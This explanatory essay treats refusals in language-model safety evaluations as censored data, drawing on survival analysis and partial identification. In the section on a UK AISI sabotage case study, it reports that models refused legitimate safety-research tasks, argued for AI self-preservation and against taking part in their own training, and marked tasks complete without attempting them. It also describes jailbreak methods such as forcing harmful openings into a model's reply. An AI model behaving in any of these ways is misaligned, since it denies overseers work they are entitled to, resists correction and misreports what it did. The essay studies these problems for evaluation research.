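# Treating early refusals as censored data in language model safety evaluations

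## What does an immediate refusal tell an evaluator?

A safety evaluation of a large language model tests whether the model will help with things its developer wants it to decline, such as writing malware or planning a burglary. The evaluator sends harmful requests and records the replies. Current models refuse most of these requests when a user makes them openly, usually in the first few words, which ends the test of that request. The transcript shows that the model refused, but not what it would have written if the refusal had failed. Statisticians have long worked with observations that end early, as when a medical trial closes while most of its patients are still alive, and their methods might also extract information from refusals. Whether they can depends on what a refusal is and how it comes about.

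### How models refuse and how evaluators count it

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and adds it to the text. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as drawing token $y_t$ from $P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $x$ is the request, $y_{<t}$ is everything the model has written so far and $\theta$ is its learned weights. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so the opening of a reply affects the rest. The procedure has no separate step for deciding whether to help.

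The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two main stages in training such a model. Pre-training on enormous amounts of text produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge and continues whatever text it gets. Post-training then refines it, partly on example responses and partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Safety training belongs to this second stage, and most of what it visibly teaches is refusal. The refusals can be very uniform. When Gu and colleagues gave 50 harmful requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small model that Meta released in 2023, every refusal began with the token "I", followed by "cannot fulfill" in 96% of them and "apologize" in the rest. An immediate refusal is a response that declines in its opening words, as these do.

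To score replies, evaluators need a fixed list of requests (a benchmark) and a judge, the person or program that labels each response as refused, safe or harmful. A harmful completion is a response that the judge rates as giving real help with a harmful request, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that end in one. A judge can be a simple search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier or a second language model with written instructions. Judges often disagree. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight of them on the same 1,040 responses from two models under attack and got success rates between 1.9% and 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. Part of the gap comes from differing standards, since some judges count anything short of a refusal as a success, while others also require the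 reply to be capable of doing harm.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares model judges with 6,642 human labels on a five-level scale, from explicit refusal to full compliance, and finds that the judges are only a little more accurate than chance under attack conditions. But the labellers saw only responses that a first automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded nearly all the easy cases, such as plain refusals. In the comparison by Wan and colleagues, all eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 responses and disagreed on only 112. One moderation tool did flag a few dozen refusals as harmful, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons, but a better judge avoids this error. So an evaluator can usually trust the label "refused", but it is harder to know what to infer from it.

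### Two models with the same score

Suppose two models each refuse 100 out of 100 harmful requests, so both score zero harmful completions on the benchmark. The first would stop even if its reply began with compliance, whether a sentence later or halfway down the list of instructions. The second refuses because its replies to such requests nearly always begin with "I cannot", and a refusal follows from those words. If its reply began with another word, either by chance during sampling or because someone inserted it, this model would carry on to the end of the harmful answer. Testing ten thousand more requests of the same sort would show more precisely how often the refusal opening fails, but if failures are rare enough, it would provide almost no evidence about what happens after one. The two models differ in their safety depth, which is how far a test has to push, on some named scale, before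 the model gives a harmful completion.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) came close to building the second model in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, the source of the contrast. They used HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, with GPT-4 as judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with either "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma-7b-1.1-IT began 96.7% with "I am unable". They then took the base models, which had no safety training, forced each reply to begin with a stock refusal phrase, and let the model write the rest.

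The Llama-2-7B base model gave harmful completions to 68.6% of the requests. When its responses were forced to open with a refusal, the rate dropped to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. The phrase "I apologize, but I cannot" produced the lowest rate for both models. The safety-trained Gemma scored 2.1% without a forced opening, so on this benchmark a base model forced to start with that phrase did about as well as a safety-trained one.

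That shows the shortcut is available. To see whether trained models take it, Qi and colleagues measured where in a response the trained model's predictions differ from those of its base model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, at token position $k$:

$$D_k = \sum_v \pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k}) \, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

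The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. If the two models assign the same probabilities, $D_k$ is zero. Suppose instead that the base model gives "I" a 10% chance and the trained model gives it 99%, with one other token taking the remainder. $D_k$ is then about 2.2. For the text $y$, Qi and colleagues used harmful answers from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards broken, so $D_k$ compares the two models' predictions after the first $k-1$ tokens of a harmful answer.

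For both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. A little way into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model was predicting roughly what its base model would predict. This fits the same paper's finding that harmful completions become more common as the forced harmful opening gets longer. The paper's term for this pattern is shallow safety alignment.

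### Why training settles on the opening words

Qi and colleagues attribute the unintended concentration of refusals at the start of responses to the training data. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start by helping and then refuse, so the data contain no refusals from the middle of a harmful answer. Reinforcement learning does not fill the gap, because it rewards only responses the model itself produces. Once the model has learned to open with a refusal, it almost never opens any other way, so whatever it would do after a different opening goes unpenalised. Gu and colleagues add that the usual training objectives penalise moving away from the base model, and changing a few early tokens can change the whole response while incurring little of that penalty.

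In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) give another reason, based on how models learn. A base model can already finish a refusal, as the forced openings showed, so they argue that training on the later tokens changes the model little. If the base model already gives the next token a probability above $1-\epsilon$, then the gradient of its predictions at that position, which training uses to adjust the weights, is smaller than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ for some constant $C$. When $\epsilon$ is tiny, so is the adjustment. However, the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured in two Llama base models climb steeply after the first few positions but settle nearer to one half than to one. At $\epsilon = 0.5$, the factor $\sqrt{2\epsilon}$ equals 1 and the bound constrains nothing. The measurements support the tendency but do not show that the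 theorem applies to real models, and Lyu and colleagues themselves present them as a soft version of its assumption.

Young (2026) proves in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?* that training to minimise expected harm sends no signal from the harm term to positions beyond the "harm horizon", the point where the harmfulness of the finished response is settled. Let $h_t$ be the expected harmfulness of the finished response given its first $t$ tokens. Position $t$ receives a signal only to the extent that the choice of token there changes $h_t$. Suppose half of a model's responses open with a refusal and end up harmless, while the other half open with compliance and end up harmful. Expected harm is 0.5 before the first token. After it, $h_1$ is either 0 or 1, and no later token changes the expected harm. The first token therefore accounts for all the variance in harm, 0.25, and every later position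 gets a gradient of exactly zero. The model keeps its base behaviour at those later positions, and better optimisation does not change this.

The proof is sound as far as it goes, but it depends on "settled" meaning settled across the responses that the model actually produces in training. A harmful answer that breaks off in the middle would put some of the variance later and move the horizon later too, but a model that always refuses at once never generates one. Young's remedy is to add a term that rewards recovery from harmful openings, which gives later positions a training signal. The shallow pattern therefore follows from common training objectives applied to common data. It does not necessarily hold for all language models, and an evaluator cannot infer the pattern from a refusal.

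### Training that moves the difference elsewhere

More recent work supports this, mostly in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) tracks the same divergence along these chains. Models trained with two existing schemes, STAR-1 and SafeChain, show low or steadily falling values, so they drift back towards the base model as the reasoning gets longer, while the paper's own scheme keeps the divergence high. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports high values across token positions on safety data and low ones on general data. Both papers interpret sustained high divergence as deep alignment. Divergence alone would be weak evidence for that, though, because it shows that training changed the predictions at a position but not whether the change was an improvement.

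*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest departure from the 2024 pattern. It accepts that the effect of safety training is shallow and moves that effect into text the model has to write before its reply: an assessment of what the user wants, then a one-word decision such as REFUSE or COMPLY. In one version of the training, a simple rule rewards the model for choosing the right word for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless. To isolate the effect of training, the paper compares the trained model with the same model under the same instructions but without the training. The two diverged across the whole assessment rather than mainly in the first few tokens, and the divergence peaked around the decision and faded as the reply went on.

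Ma and colleagues also overwrote the decision in 104 held-out attack conversations. With REFUSE forced, even the untrained versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B gave safe replies every time. This resembles the 2024 result from forcing an apology, except that they forced a label instead of a phrase. With COMPLY forced, the safety of the untrained versions collapsed, but the trained versions stayed far safer, so some of what they had learned did not depend on the decision. An evaluator who saw only the final replies would find refusals in their opening words, as with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and could not tell that the words that mattered had come earlier.

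### When the refused task was the test

When an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot will help with a request, a refusal shows that it won't. If the evaluator is looking for something else, a refusal may not show it. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem with agents, which are models that work through a task in steps using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. An agent's refusal is immediate if it declines before taking its first action.

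In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, for example by quietly doing a poor job. The models were GPT-5 and three from Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, called Opus 4.5 Preview. A second language model, the evaluator model, played the user and supplied the results of the tested model's tool calls. Some tasks had aims that a model might object to, such as reducing self-preservation in AI models or making them less ready to report wrongdoing. Others were ordinary research, such as improving performance in mathematics. The researchers also varied whether the research was about the tested model itself, and whether that model worked alone or with a user.

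The study found no sabotage. An automatic judge flagged a small share of runs, and every flagged run that people then reviewed was a false alarm. However, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 frequently refused the safety research tasks. Opus 4.1 did so much less, and GPT-5 showed nothing similar. The study charts the refusal rates without giving percentages, but the aim of the research clearly drove the refusals. Telling the agent that the work would change its own model made no overall difference. When they refused, Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 said that a model's self-preservation could be legitimate, that they should not take part in their own training, or that a change of this size needed human approval.

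The evaluator model could roll a conversation back to an earlier point and try another approach, and often did so after a refusal, so one scenario can have several branches with different outcomes. Souly and colleagues count these refusals in three ways: on the last branch only, on any branch, and as an average over all branches. If the agent refused on the first two branches of every scenario and did the task on the third and last, the refusal rate would be 0%, 100% or 67%, respectively.

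Each figure would be correct for a different question. The last branch shows how far the evaluator model could get by persisting. The any-branch count shows how often the agent refused at least once, and more attempts can raise it but not lower it. The average depends on the number of attempts and when they stopped, so it is awkward to compare between models if one provoked more rollbacks.

When an agent working alone stopped without marking the task as complete, the evaluator model had to send at least five notifications asking it to continue before rolling back. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 often avoided these notifications by marking the task as complete without attempting it. Occasionally, they started work after two or three notifications, having reconsidered whether the task was harmful. A test that stopped at the first response would have recorded those runs as refusals.

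A refused task is weak evidence about sabotage because an agent has to do a task to sabotage it. Suppose an evaluator sets 100 tasks and sees no sabotage. If the agent attempted all of them, and the runs are independent, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the sabotage rate on such tasks is below about 3%. If the agent refused 60, the evaluator can only say that the rate is below about 7%, and only for the kind of task the agent was willing to do. The refused tasks are also not a random sample. Opus 4.5 Preview and Sonnet 4.5 refused most where they objected to the purpose of the research, which is also where an evaluator would first look for a motive to sabotage it.

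A model that objects openly has still shown its overseers that it disagrees, and open objection is much better than covert obstruction. The rollbacks also recovered some of what the refusals hid, since some agents did the work on a later branch and reviewers found no sabotage there. But the evaluator model had changed its approach before those branches, so the task was not quite the one the agent first refused. The agents also sometimes suspected a test. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for Opus 4.5 Preview.

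A model that refuses a task may still do it later. During the institute's own research, Sonnet 4.5 declined to help a researcher edit transcripts so that models under test would report being in real use. After the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, Sonnet 4.5 did it, but Opus 4.5 Preview still refused. An evaluator would especially want to check for sabotage when a model does a job it has objected to, but a test that ends at the refusal produces no such work to check. The institute tried to address this gap in a later evaluation by giving models runs that were already half finished.

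## Is an immediate refusal a censored observation?

If a medical study ends while a patient is still alive, statisticians call that patient's survival time right-censored, because they know only that it is longer than the time they observed. A refusal looks similar, since it shows only that the model did not comply with one plain request.

Discarding censored values causes serious errors. *Survival and time-to-event*, an online tutorial, illustrates this with a US health survey of 56,253 people, 8,366 of whom died during follow-up. A model trained only on those deaths made reasonable-looking predictions for other people who had died, but it predicted that 58.5% of the survivors would already have died. Its training data contained nobody who outlived the study, so it could not predict a long life. An evaluator would make the same mistake by using only the prompts on which a model gave way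 to judge how easily it gives way.

Survival analysis avoids this by using both the deaths and the survivors. To apply it to refusals, an evaluator first needs to specify what quantity a refusal could censor.

### Defining safety depth

Fix a model, a judge and a scale of stress levels $d = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, on which level 0 is a single plain request. The safety depth of a prompt is the lowest level at which the model gives a harmful completion:

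$$D = \min\{d \ge 0 : \text{the model gives a harmful completion at level } d\}$$

If no level produces one, $D$ is infinite. The survival function $S(d) = P(D > d)$ is the chance of getting through every level up to and including $d$ without a harmful completion. This probability covers both the choice of prompt and the randomness in how the model picks its tokens. The hazard $h(d) = P(D = d \mid D > d-1)$ is the chance of a harmful completion at level $d$ given none so far, so

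$$S(d) = \prod_{j=0}^{d} \bigl(1 - h(j)\bigr)$$

If a tenth of prompts fail at level 0 and a third of the rest fail at level 1, then $S(0) = 0.9$ and $S(1) = 0.6$.

The scale value $d$ can be the number of fresh attempts after the first, or the number of tokens in the harmful opening that the evaluator writes into the model's own turn. It can also be the number of rewordings after the original request, or the number of task steps already complete when the model has to act.

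These depths can differ. If a model refuses only because its replies open with "I cannot", and that opening fails to appear once in a million draws, then the model's depth is very large when measured in attempts but only one token when measured in forced tokens.

Even the ranking of models can change with the scale, as Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues found in *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026). They gave 100 harmful requests to four small open models. When the models always chose the most likely token, none gave a harmful reply to a plain request. The researchers then explored up to two of the most likely tokens at each of eight steps, had another model judge the resulting openings, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, 0.004 for two Qwen2.5 models and 0.002 for Llama-3.1-8B. Across 18 rewordings, however, the highest totals averaged about 0.91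 for the Qwen models, 0.78 for Mistral and 0.14 for Llama. The Qwen models' refusals therefore look much deeper than Mistral's if a user repeats the same request, but shallower if the user rewords it.

These totals cover only the first eight tokens of an answer, so they mostly measure how readily the model starts to comply. They also carry some information about full answers. Kapoor and colleagues sampled 100 complete responses for each of 540 combinations of request and rewording, and found a rank correlation between the totals and the actual rate of harmful responses of 0.53 to 0.73, depending on the model.

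### Hard cases for the definition

A model that has never learned any chemistry cannot give real help with a chemical weapon at any stress level, so its depth on such prompts is infinite even if it has had no safety training. The definition counts harmful completions and ignores why they are absent. This is right for estimating the danger from the model as it stands, but misleading for predicting what would happen if someone gave the model the missing knowledge.

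An evaluator can deal with this by reporting ability next to depth. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) does something similar by multiplying a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its ability on harmless ones. According to the toolkit's documentation, the product may overstate the danger if the model is worse at the dangerous questions. Refusals can also hide ability altogether. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), after the researchers removed some of the models' weights, the models sometimes refused nearly everything, including requests merely to recognise or explain harm. The researchers could not tell whether the models had lost these abilities or still had them behind a "refusal gate".

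Some models start to comply and then stop. If the reply breaks off before giving real help, there is no harmful completion at that level, so $D$ is higher. But a run that ends in a refusal can still be harmful. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models 430 pieces of vulnerable software and asked them, in separate runs, to analyse the flaw, demonstrate it and exploit it. Twelve runs by Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra ended in a refusal but left a working demonstration or exploit in the workspace. To get $D$ right, the judge has to grade everything a run produced, not just its last message.

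A model may also recover after giving harmful help. *TAF-MED* (2026), a study of three-turn medical conversations, tracks both failures after a safe first answer and recoveries after an unsafe one. Depth records only the first failure, so evaluators interested in recovery have to report it separately.

The hardest case is a model that becomes more cautious under stress. On a subset of 50 tasks, Saebo and colleagues added a sentence or two about who the user was and why they were asking. GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate on risky requests fell from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%, depending on the wording. Claude Opus 5.5 still refused every risky request, and its compliance with safe requests fell from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7%. The same additions made one model less cautious and the other more cautious, so they can't serve as increasing levels of stress for both.

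$D$ still has a value for such a model, because either there is a lowest level at which it fails or it fails at none. But an evaluator who goes straight to level 5 and gets a refusal cannot record $D > 5$, since the model might have failed at level 3. The evaluator would also need to test every lower level or have good reason to think that failure becomes more likely as the level rises. The attempts scale doesn't have this problem, because nobody can make a fifth attempt without making the first four.

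### Kinds of incomplete observation

Right censoring is one of several ways in which an observation can be incomplete, and refusals can produce all of them.

| Kind | What the analyst has | Example with a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Right censoring | A level that the value exceeds | The model refuses 20 attempts and the budget runs out |
| Truncation | No record that the case exists | A log of successful attacks omits the prompts that the model refused |
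| Competing event | An event that rules out the event of interest | An agent declines before its first action, so that run cannot end in a harmful completion |
| Missing outcome | A gap where an outcome could have been | Someone loses the file with a response's refusal score |
| Outcome that does not exist | Nothing to record | The quality of the instructions in a reply that gave none |

The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* were a truncated sample because they covered only responses that an automatic judge had already flagged. Missing outcomes are also common. An audit in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that 109 to 112 files of refusal scores were missing for each of three safety benchmarks. Running the judge again could, in principle, recover those scores.

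Rerunning a test cannot recover an outcome that never existed. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024), a guide to defining what a clinical trial measures, gives the example of an asthma patient who dies in week 6 of a trial that measures lung function in week 12. Nobody could have taken the week-12 measurement, so it is not missing. Statisticians call this truncation by death, although the patient, unlike a truncated case, does appear in the data. *Causal Inference* (Ding and Li, 2017) adds hourly wages after a job-training programme, which are undefined for people without a job. Analysts used to treat both as ordinary missing data, which assumes that dead patients have a definite lung function and unemployed people have a definite wage.

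Both problems can occur in one study. *Causal Inference with Outcomes Truncated by Death and Missing Not at Random* (2024) describes a trial that counted patients' CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, after about two years. By then, some patients had died and others had dropped out, possibly because they were in poor health. Estimating the missing cell counts makes sense for the dropouts but not for the patients who had died.

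The severity of a harmful answer, like the cell count of a dead patient, is undefined when the model does not comply. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions and scored how usable the dangerous content was whenever a model complied. For this reason, they always report severity together with how often the model did not comply. The models that resisted pressure best did not give less usable content when they did comply.

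A blocked answer to a harmless question is harder to classify. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, human graders gave zero to all 41 blank responses in the main run. In a larger run, safety guardrails caused 47 failures by Claude Fable 5. Zero is a fair score for how useful the service was to someone with that question, but it is wrong as a measure of the model's linguistic ability, since the model might have known the answer.

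### One refusal on different scales

The right label for a refusal also depends on the scale. When an evaluator asks the same thing again from scratch, each refusal is a trial that the model has survived. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, define the time to an unsafe response as

$$T = \min\{j \ge 1 : Y^j = 1\}$$

where $Y^j$ is 1 if the $j$-th response is unsafe. With harmful completions as the unsafe responses, $T$ is the depth in attempts plus one. The evaluator observes only $\min(T, C)$, where $C$ is the number of responses that the budget allows for that prompt. If the first nine responses are refusals and the tenth is harmful, $D$ is exactly 9 and there is no censoring at all. If all ten are refusals and the money runs out, the budget has censored $D$. The method requires $C$ to be independent of $T$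 for any given prompt, and the evaluator can guarantee this by fixing the budget before sampling.

Within a single response or agent run, a refusal is a competing event, which Young, Stensrud and colleagues (2018) define in *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* as one that makes the event of interest impossible. For example, a fatal heart attack rules out a later death from prostate cancer. Statisticians have long debated whether competing events are a form of censoring. Young and colleagues argue that it depends on the quantity the analyst wants, because a censoring event is one that leaves later values of that quantity unknown.

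That work is about patients, not refusals, but the same reasoning applies to refusals. Suppose an evaluator starts 100 agent runs. The agent declines 90 of them before acting and carries on with 10, of which 4 end in harm. The risk of harm with refusals left in place is 4%. The refusals are not censored observations for this quantity, because the evaluator knows that none of the 90 runs ended in harm. All 90 outcomes are unknown, however, if the evaluator wants to estimate the risk with refusals somehow eliminated. Treating them as ordinary censored values would give 40%, on the assumption that the refused runs would have gone like the others.

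The main obstacle to treating refusals as censoring is the assumption that censoring is independent of the outcome. When observation is measured in attempts, the evaluator decides when to stop and can make that decision independent of the outcome. Within a run, the model ends observation by refusing, and it probably refuses more often when the task is more dangerous. Young and colleagues describe the assumption as untestable and add that even a randomised trial cannot guarantee it, because nobody can assign competing events at random.

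The same distinction applies to the effects of training. The total effect of safety training on harmful completions includes the effect of making the model refuse. The direct effect is what would remain if the model never refused. For a model whose safety depends entirely on its opening words, the total effect is large and the direct effect is close to zero.

*When Refusals Fail* (2025) found that some agents refuse right after reading the task and others only after several steps, perhaps because a search looks harmless while posting the result does not. In tests by Saebo and colleagues, 863 of GPT-6 Astra's 865 refusals were immediate, while Claude Opus 4.8 used an average of 246,873 tokens before refusing. A run that ends in a late refusal at least shows how the model behaved before refusing.

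On the forced-token scale, a plain request tests only level 0. A refusal implies that $D > 0$, and further refusals of plain requests do not raise this bound. The observation of $D$ is therefore right-censored in the strict sense, but at 0, the lowest possible value.

### Five hundred refusals

Suppose that an evaluator sends a model 500 different harmful prompts, once each, and the model refuses all of them at once. On the forced-token scale, every prompt has a depth censored at zero. The probability of these data, if the prompts are independent, is

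$$L = S(0)^{500}$$

This expression depends on the survival function only through its value at zero. The curve could stay at 1 forever, meaning that no opening of any length would produce a harmful completion. It could also drop from 1 to 0 at the first forced token, meaning that every prompt would then produce one. Both curves, and every curve between them, have $S(0) = 1$ and make the 500 refusals certain, so no statistical test on these data can favour one over another.

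The hazard at level 1, $h(1)$, cannot be estimated either. An analyst would estimate it by dividing the number of prompts that failed at level 1 by the number at risk there, meaning those that had survived level 0 and were still under observation. No prompt was under observation at level 1, so the estimate is 0 divided by 0. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to estimate a survival curve, subtracts each such fraction from one and multiplies the results, so it gives no estimate beyond level 0.

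A survival curve can be estimated even from heavily censored data. The tutorial drew one for the health survey, although 85% of the participants were still alive at the end of follow-up. The researchers had followed people for different lengths of time, up to 249 months, and thousands had died during that period. By contrast, the 500 refusals include no failures and no observation beyond time zero.

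Further refusals at level 0 would tighten the estimate of the failure rate there but give no information about the curve beyond zero. If the 500 prompts are a random sample from some larger pool, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.6% of prompts in that pool would fail at level 0. With 5,000 refusals, the limit would be about 0.06%. A Bayesian analyst who regarded the hazards beyond zero as independent of the hazard at zero would not change their beliefs about the hazards beyond zero in either case.

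An analyst could fill the gap by assuming, for example, that the hazard is the same at every level. A hazard below 0.6% would then mean that more than 96% of prompts survive five forced tokens. But beyond level 0, that result comes entirely from the assumption, which contradicts Qi and colleagues' finding that harmful completions became more common as the forced opening got longer.

Real evaluations can come close to this example. Five of the seven closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested each refused all 860 risky requests, which asked them to demonstrate or exploit a flaw. GPT-6 Astra, one of the five, refused nearly all of them immediately.

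### Refusals as missing answers

Another approach treats the refused answers as missing data and estimates them from the answers that the model did give. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) develops this approach for classifiers that can decline to answer when unsure. In one of its examples, a self-driving car's classifier hands control back to the driver when it is uncertain. If the driver is not paying attention, the car may have to act on the withheld prediction, so the quality of that prediction matters. Similarly, the answer a language model would have given if it hadn't refused matters because refusals sometimes fail.

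Let $X$ be the input, let $R = 1$ if the classifier abstains and $R = 0$ otherwise, and let $V$ be the score its prediction would get, whether or not it abstains. The counterfactual score $\psi = E[V]$ is the average score the classifier would have if it could not abstain. The evaluator sees $V$ only when $R = 0$. Two conditions make it possible to calculate $\psi$ from what the evaluator sees.

The first is that scores are missing at random: given the input, abstaining is independent of the score, written $V \perp R \mid X$. The classifier may abstain more on hard inputs, as long as the inputs account for the pattern. The second condition, positivity, requires some $\epsilon > 0$ such that

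$$P(R = 1 \mid X) \le 1 - \epsilon$$

Every kind of input must have some chance of getting an answer. Under both conditions,

$$\psi = E[\mu_0(X)], \qquad \mu_0(x) = E[V \mid R = 0, X = x]$$

The evaluator averages the scores of the answered cases for each kind of input, then averages those results over all inputs, including those on which the classifier abstained.

In an example from the paper, a classifier gets 100 inputs. It answers the 50 easy ones correctly. On the 50 hard ones it would be right 80% of the time, but it abstains at random on 40 of them and gets 8 of the other 10 right. Its accuracy on the inputs it answered is 58 out of 60, or 97%. Counting each answered hard input five times, to account for the 40 abstentions, gives 80% for the hard half and a counterfactual score of 90% overall.

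Now suppose that the classifier abstained on all 50 hard inputs. There would be no answers from which to estimate its accuracy on hard inputs, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. This is why the method fails when abstention is deterministic. Choe and colleagues got a correct result in one test that broke the positivity condition, comparing two image classifiers whose true scores were equal. They attribute this to luck, since the two classifiers happened to abstain on similar images and to have similar hidden scores on them. They could check this because they had the hidden predictions, which an outside evaluator would not have.

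A classifier tested on new data automatically satisfies the missing-at-random condition, because it decides whether to abstain without seeing the correct label. A language model that refuses immediately has no finished answer to withhold, so the evaluator has to define what the answer would have been without the refusal. If that means sampling from the same prompt until the model answers, the condition holds by construction for that prompt, since every draw comes from the same distribution. But an evaluator with one response per prompt has to use answers to other prompts, for example by substituting answered questions about malware for refused ones. The model probably refuses the worst requests in each category, so this substitution would make it look safer than it is.

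Positivity is the larger problem. If the model always picks its most likely token, it will refuse the same prompt every time. Random sampling gives other openings some chance, which technically satisfies positivity. But if that chance is one in a million, an evaluator needs about a million draws to see one answer, and the estimate rests on a few cases with very large weights. Many refusals also come from outside the model. Among the closed models that Saebo and colleagues tested, 5,586 of 5,614 refusals came from the provider's content filters, or from a switch to another model when a filter was triggered. A filter that always blocks a given request leaves no chance of an answer.

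To solve this, Choe and colleagues suggest that an auditor could require the vendor to supply a version of the classifier that answers every input with some agreed minimum probability $\epsilon$. For harmful requests, no developer should release such a version to the public, but a developer could give one to evaluators under controlled access. Even with a small $\epsilon$, evaluators could then observe answers that they could not recover by analyzing ordinary refusals.

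### What would have happened without the refusal?

This depends on what it would mean for the model not to have refused. Kahan and colleagues discuss asthma patients who stop taking a drug because it gives them headaches. A researcher might ask how these patients would have done had they continued. The answer could depend on whether they continued with a painkiller, on a lower dose, or with the headaches, so the question is not well defined until the researcher specifies the mechanism. Kahan and colleagues add that for death there is usually no such mechanism to specify.

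Refusals are easier in this respect because an evaluator can remove or bypass them, but the ways of doing so show different things. Sampling again shows what the model writes in the rare cases where it does not refuse. Forcing the opening words of a response shows how the model continues text that it might never have produced. Switching off a provider's filter may reveal only that the model refuses too. Jin and colleagues therefore count refusals that the model wrote separately from requests that the service silently dropped (up to 78.6% for one model).

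Changing the safety training is another possible intervention. For *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), OpenAI trained two models that differed only in their safety training. One learned to refuse, and the other learned to give the most helpful answer that is still safe. The second model's answers show one possible replacement for a refusal, but they are not evidence of what the first model would write if it failed to refuse.

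An evaluator can also avoid the hypothetical by asking a different question. One option is to count a refusal as a safe outcome, as the attack success rate does. Kahan and colleagues call this a composite strategy, and it always involves a value judgement. *Causal Inference for All* (2026) notes that studies often set quality of life after death to zero, although death is not always clearly worse than survival in a very poor state. Similarly, if every refusal gets the top safety score, a needless refusal scores as well as a careful answer. Another option is to judge only what happened before the refusal, as researchers do when they study patients' quality of life only up to death. That would catch the exploits left in the workspace, but an immediate refusal leaves nothing to judge.

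A comparison of two models could also use only the prompts that both would answer. This adapts the statistician Donald Rubin's proposal, described by Ding and Li, to compare treatments among patients who would survive under either. Doctors cannot identify those patients because each gets only one treatment, but an evaluator can send every prompt to both models. Without this restriction, each model is measured on its own selection of prompts. Each model's collapse rate in *TAF-MED*, for instance, includes only conversations in which its first answer was safe. However, the restriction leaves no prompts to compare if either model refuses them all.

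An evaluator who wants to know what the model would do if it didn't refuse has to choose an intervention, and the sensible choice depends on who might get past the refusal in practice. Someone running an open model on their own computer can write the opening of its reply, so depth in forced tokens measures a real danger. A customer of a service that doesn't allow this can still ask again, reword the request or split the task into steps.

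## How much can be concluded without knowing what lies behind the refusals?

Before trying to get past the refusals, an evaluator can set limits on what doing so would reveal. Some limits follow from arithmetic alone, but tighter ones require assumptions about the model. The assumptions that narrow the range most are usually the hardest to defend.

### The widest range

Suppose an evaluator sends a model 1,000 harmful prompts, once each. The model refuses 960 and answers 40, and the judge rates 10 of the answers as harmful completions. The evaluator wants to know what share of the 1,000 prompts would have ended in a harmful completion if the model had not refused.

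Let $R = 1$ if the model refuses a prompt and $R = 0$ if it answers. Let $Y = 1$ if the response is harmful. For a refused prompt, $Y$ describes what the model would write once the evaluator had removed the refusal in some agreed way. The law of total probability splits the share into a part for answered prompts and a part for refused ones:

$$P(Y=1) = P(Y=1 \mid R=0)\,P(R=0) + P(Y=1 \mid R=1)\,P(R=1)$$

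The test supplies every term except $P(Y=1 \mid R=1)$, the harmful share among refused prompts. If $q$ stands for that share, then

$$P(Y=1) = 0.25 \times 0.04 + q \times 0.96 = 0.01 + 0.96q$$

Since $q$ can be anything from 0 to 1, the answer can be anything from 1% to 97%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out this argument for surveys and medical trials with missing outcomes, and the algebra is the same for refusals. The range is sharp, meaning every value in it fits the data, so narrowing it requires another assumption.

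Evaluators usually report a single number instead. Counting refusals as safe sets $q$ to 0 and gives 1%. Dropping the refusals gives 10 out of 40, or 25%, and assumes that refused prompts would produce harmful answers as often as answered ones did. The 1% is the correct success rate for plain requests, but neither number is a good estimate of what lies behind the refusals unless the evaluator can defend the value of $q$ it implies.

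The range is 96 percentage points wide, equal to the refusal rate, so testing more prompts would locate its ends more precisely without bringing them closer together. Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and the accepted assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) stresses that identification is a matter of degree. For the five closed models that refused all 860 risky requests in the tests by Saebo and colleagues, the range runs from 0% to 100%, so the data do not narrow it at all.

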